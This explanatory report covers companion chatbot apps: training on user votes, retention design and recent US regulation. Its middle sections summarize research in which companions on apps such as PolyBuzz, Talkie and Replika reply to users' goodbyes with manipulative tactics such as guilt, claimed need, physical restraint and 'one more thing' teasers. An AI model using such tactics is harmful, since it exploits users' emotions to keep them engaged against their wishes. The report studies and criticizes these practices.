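The descriptions of Muse and Harbinger claim fewer clichés but give no counts or reader comparisons. Latitude's only figure predates both models and comes from the 2023 update to Dragon, which did 5–10% better in blind tests. That update was meant to reduce clichés and repetition, and Latitude says early testing found less of both. It does not say how many testers there were or whether they judged the phrasing or the story as a whole. At least one Harbinger user has since asked for a version with less repetition.

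### What general readers and trained writers prefer

Training on users' votes can improve the writing only as far as users notice and reward good writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the tastes of 28 people from graduate writing programs with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Each reader saw pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, both imitating the same well-known author, and chose the better one without knowing that a trained writer had written one and an AI model the other. The readers made 10,920 judgments in total.

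In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked only from instructions and examples. In the second, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers judged the AI excerpt better written.

| AI text | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

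The first row is calculated from the study's odds ratios, 0.13 for trained writers and 1.82 for general readers. If readers choose the AI excerpt in a fraction *p* of pairs, the odds ratio between AI and human text is (*p* / (1 − *p*))².

Trained writers marked down the AI text partly for its clichés. General readers did not penalize text that an AI detector identified as machine-written. They also barely agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.41 among trained writers. One general reader's vote is therefore a poor predictor of what the next will like, although the average over hundreds of readers showed a clear preference.

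*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in majority votes. Experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text and the gap shrank to 6.7 points, mostly because the experts' preferences changed.

General readers also preferred the fine-tuned text, so their votes can reward better writing when a model produces it. But when every candidate is full of clichés, their votes do little to train a model out of using them. This suggests that a story app would gain more from improving its training text before collecting votes than from relying on votes to fix the style.

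Neither study involved roleplay. A reader judging one polished excerpt hasn't spent a month with the same character and has no stake in what happens to her. The models in the larger study are also old. A closer test would show trained writers the story so far and the replies a player swiped through, then count how often they picked the one the player kept. In a post on training a chat service, binghe2727 warns that a model that rates higher in offline tests, which can include judgments by professional writers, may not raise engagement in an A/B test, but gives no figures.

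Tastes also vary within each group. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models a reader's judgment of a story as a weighted sum of the text's features, with different weights for each reader. The readers fell into distinct profiles that correlated strongly with expertise. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would average these profiles and might favor a style that few people would have chosen.

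Using a language model instead of users to judge replies would introduce a different bias. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit in *Too Good to Be Real?*, ranking each answer only against others to the same question. When the team asked language models for more engaging answers, the models added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers with emotional appeal and memorable expression tended to get more votes, while those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. People read those sites partly for information, so the preference for feeling over explanation may well be stronger in fiction. A story app that let a language model choose its replies could end up with characters who explain their motives at length.

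## Design that brings users back, and whether longer use does them good

A companion app can bring people back without changing its model's weights. It can send notifications, require payment for some features, or instruct its characters to ask people to stay. These methods make the effects of training harder to isolate, because they raise the same figures companies use to compare models, such as retention and time spent.

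### Unprompted messages, notifications and locked features

*SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, says that some chatbots send inactive users messages such as "I miss you", but it does not name the apps. Meta's characters have done something milder, sending unrequested pictures during a conversation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) lists notifications among the features that extend people's use of companion apps. In an A/B test of two models, sending both groups the same reminder favors neither model. But if each model writes its own reminders, one may retain more users because its reminders make people feel guilty, even if its conversations are no better.

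Streaks and points reward people for using an app, regardless of what the character writes. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used the app, which gives them a reason to open it even when they have nothing to say.

The apps also charge for a closer relationship or for more conversation. Replika puts the partner and spouse settings behind a paywall, according to the SB 243 analysis, and its blurred romantic pictures led to the same subscription. Replika has also sold packs of messages for its more advanced model. Chai's daily cap on free messages gave users a reason to pay or to come back the next day. In 2025, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, so they could earn more from a free user who stayed longer.

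### How companions reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched logs for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg" and found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to include one of these expressions.

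The researchers then tested six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so earlier chats wouldn't affect the results. Two of them read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories.

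PolyBuzz's companions used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of their replies to users' goodbyes, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish's companion never did. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user for an answer, hinted that the user would miss something by leaving, or described grabbing the user's arm. A few ignored the goodbye.

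The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives this figure for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the share is 31% when Flourish is included.

The setup may have raised the figure. GPT-4o was told to keep asking follow-up questions, and then the user left after only four exchanges. A friend might also respond to such an abrupt exit with "You're leaving already?" On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose at random among popular characters, and other users had probably written most of them. A character written as a jealous boyfriend is supposed to object when the user leaves, so some of the difference between apps may come from which characters are popular on them.

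De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a prewritten goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the app tests. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a different neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

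| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that it is too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The most effective reply was a teaser, in which Jessie mentioned "one more thing" before the user left. It drew about 16 times as many further messages as the neutral farewell, though this was only about three more messages and 82 more seconds. Users also had to write back to find out what the one more thing was.

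Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teaser raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In the main experiment, anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. This fits with people sending short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra use. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the replies increase use, because the researchers randomized the replies but not the feelings.

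The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. Some treated Jessie like a person, and one of them offered to talk again after eight that evening.

Replies in which the companion grabbed the user's arm or claimed to need them made people more likely to say they would quit the app, but the teaser did not. A company that ran an A/B test on the teaser would probably see longer conversations and few complaints. But the participants had only just met Jessie, and someone who gets a teaser every night for a month may react differently.

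### Trained behavior or written instructions

De Freitas and colleagues saw only the companions' replies, so their paper leaves open whether the behavior came from optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning. A company may have instructed its characters to keep people talking, or a character's creator may have described the character as clingy. The model may also have learned from fiction that lovers protest when one of them leaves, or from users' reactions that such protests get answers.

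Training on continuations could produce these tactics, since Chai's continuation rule penalizes polite farewells but would reward a teaser that draws three more messages. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, even though it has the best-documented history of training on continuations. This is some evidence against a simple link, but the apps also differ in their characters, models and instructions. The researchers also accessed Chai through its programming interface, which may select replies differently from the app.

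Flourish shows that a companion built on a language model can let users leave without trying to keep them. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium add-ons at the time of the study. The app may behave this way because it was trained differently or because of a single line in its instructions.

A company could separate these causes by sending the same goodbye messages to its model with and without the written instructions, and then to a copy saved before any training on user reactions. Outsiders would need access to both versions and the instructions to run this test.

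### Short conversations and loneliness

Talking to a companion can make people feel less lonely. In one of the six studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also led, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. The team attributes the benefit largely to feeling heard. It tested this by comparing a full companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a more basic chatbot.

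*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a study in which texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly assigned person. The people who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and the companion may not have remembered earlier sessions, so the comparison may have been unfair to it.

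These experiments are good evidence that a limited amount of conversation can help. They did not test whether an hour helps more than 15 minutes, and a company would need to know that before treating longer sessions as a sign of benefit.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A larger and longer trial measured how long people spent chatting but did not control it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

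On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also spent less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

People who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started with similar scores. They also reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. The researchers did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT, so these results do not show that heavy use caused the harm. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and chat more because of the breakup.

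The results for the expressive voice suggest that engaging design is not always harmful. People assigned to it chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, yet they were less lonely and less dependent than text users who chatted for as long. The advantage of voice shrank with heavier use. The comparison is also less reliable than it looks, because the assigned mode affected how long people chatted, and adjusting for that time can make the groups differ in other ways.

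The trial is weak evidence about the heaviest users of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, close to the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying paper, reports that each participant received $100 for completing the study. Chai, whose users choose to use the app, reports an average session time of 90 minutes.

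For *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Problematic use, neuroticism and social network size were among the factors that predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. The survey cannot separate cause from effect, but it suggests that two people who chat for an hour a day may be in very different situations.

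A better test would recruit adults who already use companions heavily, randomly assign half of them a daily time limit, and follow both groups for several months. If the limited group became less lonely and saw friends more often than the other group, long use was probably doing harm. If they became lonelier, the limit had taken away something that helped them.

### The argument that people return to what they value

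The companies defend engagement as a measure mainly by arguing that people come back to things they value. Microsoft's XiaoIce team reasoned this way when it tracked active users as well as conversation length.

Users' accounts partly support this. The SB 300 analysis quotes research in which people said they valued companions for emotional support, constant availability and freedom from judgment. Many used them alongside human relationships and knew they were not talking to a real person. Someone who works nights or is recovering from an illness may have good reasons to open the app every day.

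The defense is stronger for return visits than for conversation length. The farewell experiments show that a chatbot can hold people's attention without their enjoying it, and in Chai's month-long test, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. But return visits don't prove benefit either, since some are by people trying to quit.

A developer could check whether longer use does users good by asking them, a week after a visit, whether they were glad of the time they had spent. It could then compare the answers of people who returned often with those of people who returned rarely. It would also have to contact people who had deleted the app, since they may have left because the app was harming them or because they no longer needed it.

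### The reward ban that California dropped

Legislators have tried to restrict some of these features. The March 2025 draft of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the requirement also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates." The committee described this as a response to the addictive nature of the conversations.

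The draft could have affected the reroll button, because a user who swipes may get a much better reply on the second try or the ninth, which is arguably a reward after an inconsistent number of actions. A bonus for every seventh day of a streak is predictable, so it would have been safer under the first clause, but not under the second. The second clause might also have covered a chatbot trained to get more responses, even if no one had written an instruction telling it to.

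The September 4, 2025 version of the bill no longer included the ban or a requirement for independent audits. The analysis of that version does not explain why, and it still quotes a supporter praising the bill for reducing coercive behavior that could lead to addiction.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The law does not cover rewards, engagement or training.

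New York's first AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* places it in an early wave of legislation that centered on disclosures and safety protocols.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they run their companions. Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* lists them as Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's parent company. The list did not include Chai or Luka, which makes Replika, although both companies had published evidence of training on users' reactions.

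The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave the companies 45 days to answer questions about how they make money from engagement, process what users write and generate replies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that the FTC asked about subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Full answers could show whether a company rewards its models for keeping people in the app. But the inquiry is a study, not an enforcement action, so the orders do not restrict any of these practices.

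### What the 2026 laws restrict

Several states went further in 2026, mainly to protect minors. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the Oregon and Washington laws that followed SB 243. New York added a second law in October, and California passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

| Law | Takes effect | Restrictions on design for minors |
|---|---|---|
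| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Variable rewards that maximize engagement; guilt or simulated distress when a user wants to leave |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Prompts to return for emotional support; excessive praise; distress at goodbye; purchases framed as necessary to the relationship |
| New York S.9051B | January 1, 2027 | Twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery and emotional appeals |
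| California SB 1119 | Mainly July 1, 2027 | Notifications and long-term memory off by default; default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day; excessive flattery; urging frequent returns |

Oregon revived the idea that California had dropped. The goodbye rules in Oregon and Washington also match several of the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found, such as claiming to need the user. They fit the teaser less well, because a chatbot that says it has one more thing to say expresses no distress and does not obviously arouse guilt. Washington also bars statements designed to discourage breaks, and that ban might cover the teaser.

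California's law is the most specific about features. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), only a parent can change the default settings, so a teenager without a linked parent account keeps the time limits. Companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the main protections for children. They must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. A company that retrains its model every month, as Meta did, might often have to repeat parts of that assessment.

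Industry groups objected more to the New York bill than to California's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) argued that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering young people useful AI, and wanted the rules to apply only to children under 13. The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring and homework tools. The concern about vagueness has some basis, since a tutor that encourages a struggling student could be hard to distinguish from one that flatters. OpenAI supported the California law, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

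### Whether any rule reaches training

None of these laws expressly bans training on engagement signals. For adults, they mostly require disclosures and crisis protocols, and the newer ones also restrict what a companion may write to minors and how the rest of the app works for them. A company can still train on continuations or rerolls if it keeps the prohibited replies away from minors.

New York comes closest to regulating what models are trained to maximize, though its rule applies to their replies rather than their training. The New York State Senate's text prohibits replies to minors that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override the companion's safety guardrails. Proving a violation could require evidence of what the model learned to maximize. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that penalties can include shutting down a chatbot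 and destroying data.

California's SB 1119 limits what companies may do with personal information they collect from children through a companion, allowing uses such as providing the service a child has requested. If training a shared model does not count as a permitted use, a company could not train it on children's identifiable chats, swipes and ratings. It could still train the model on adults' reactions and then offer it to children, subject to the law's other protections.
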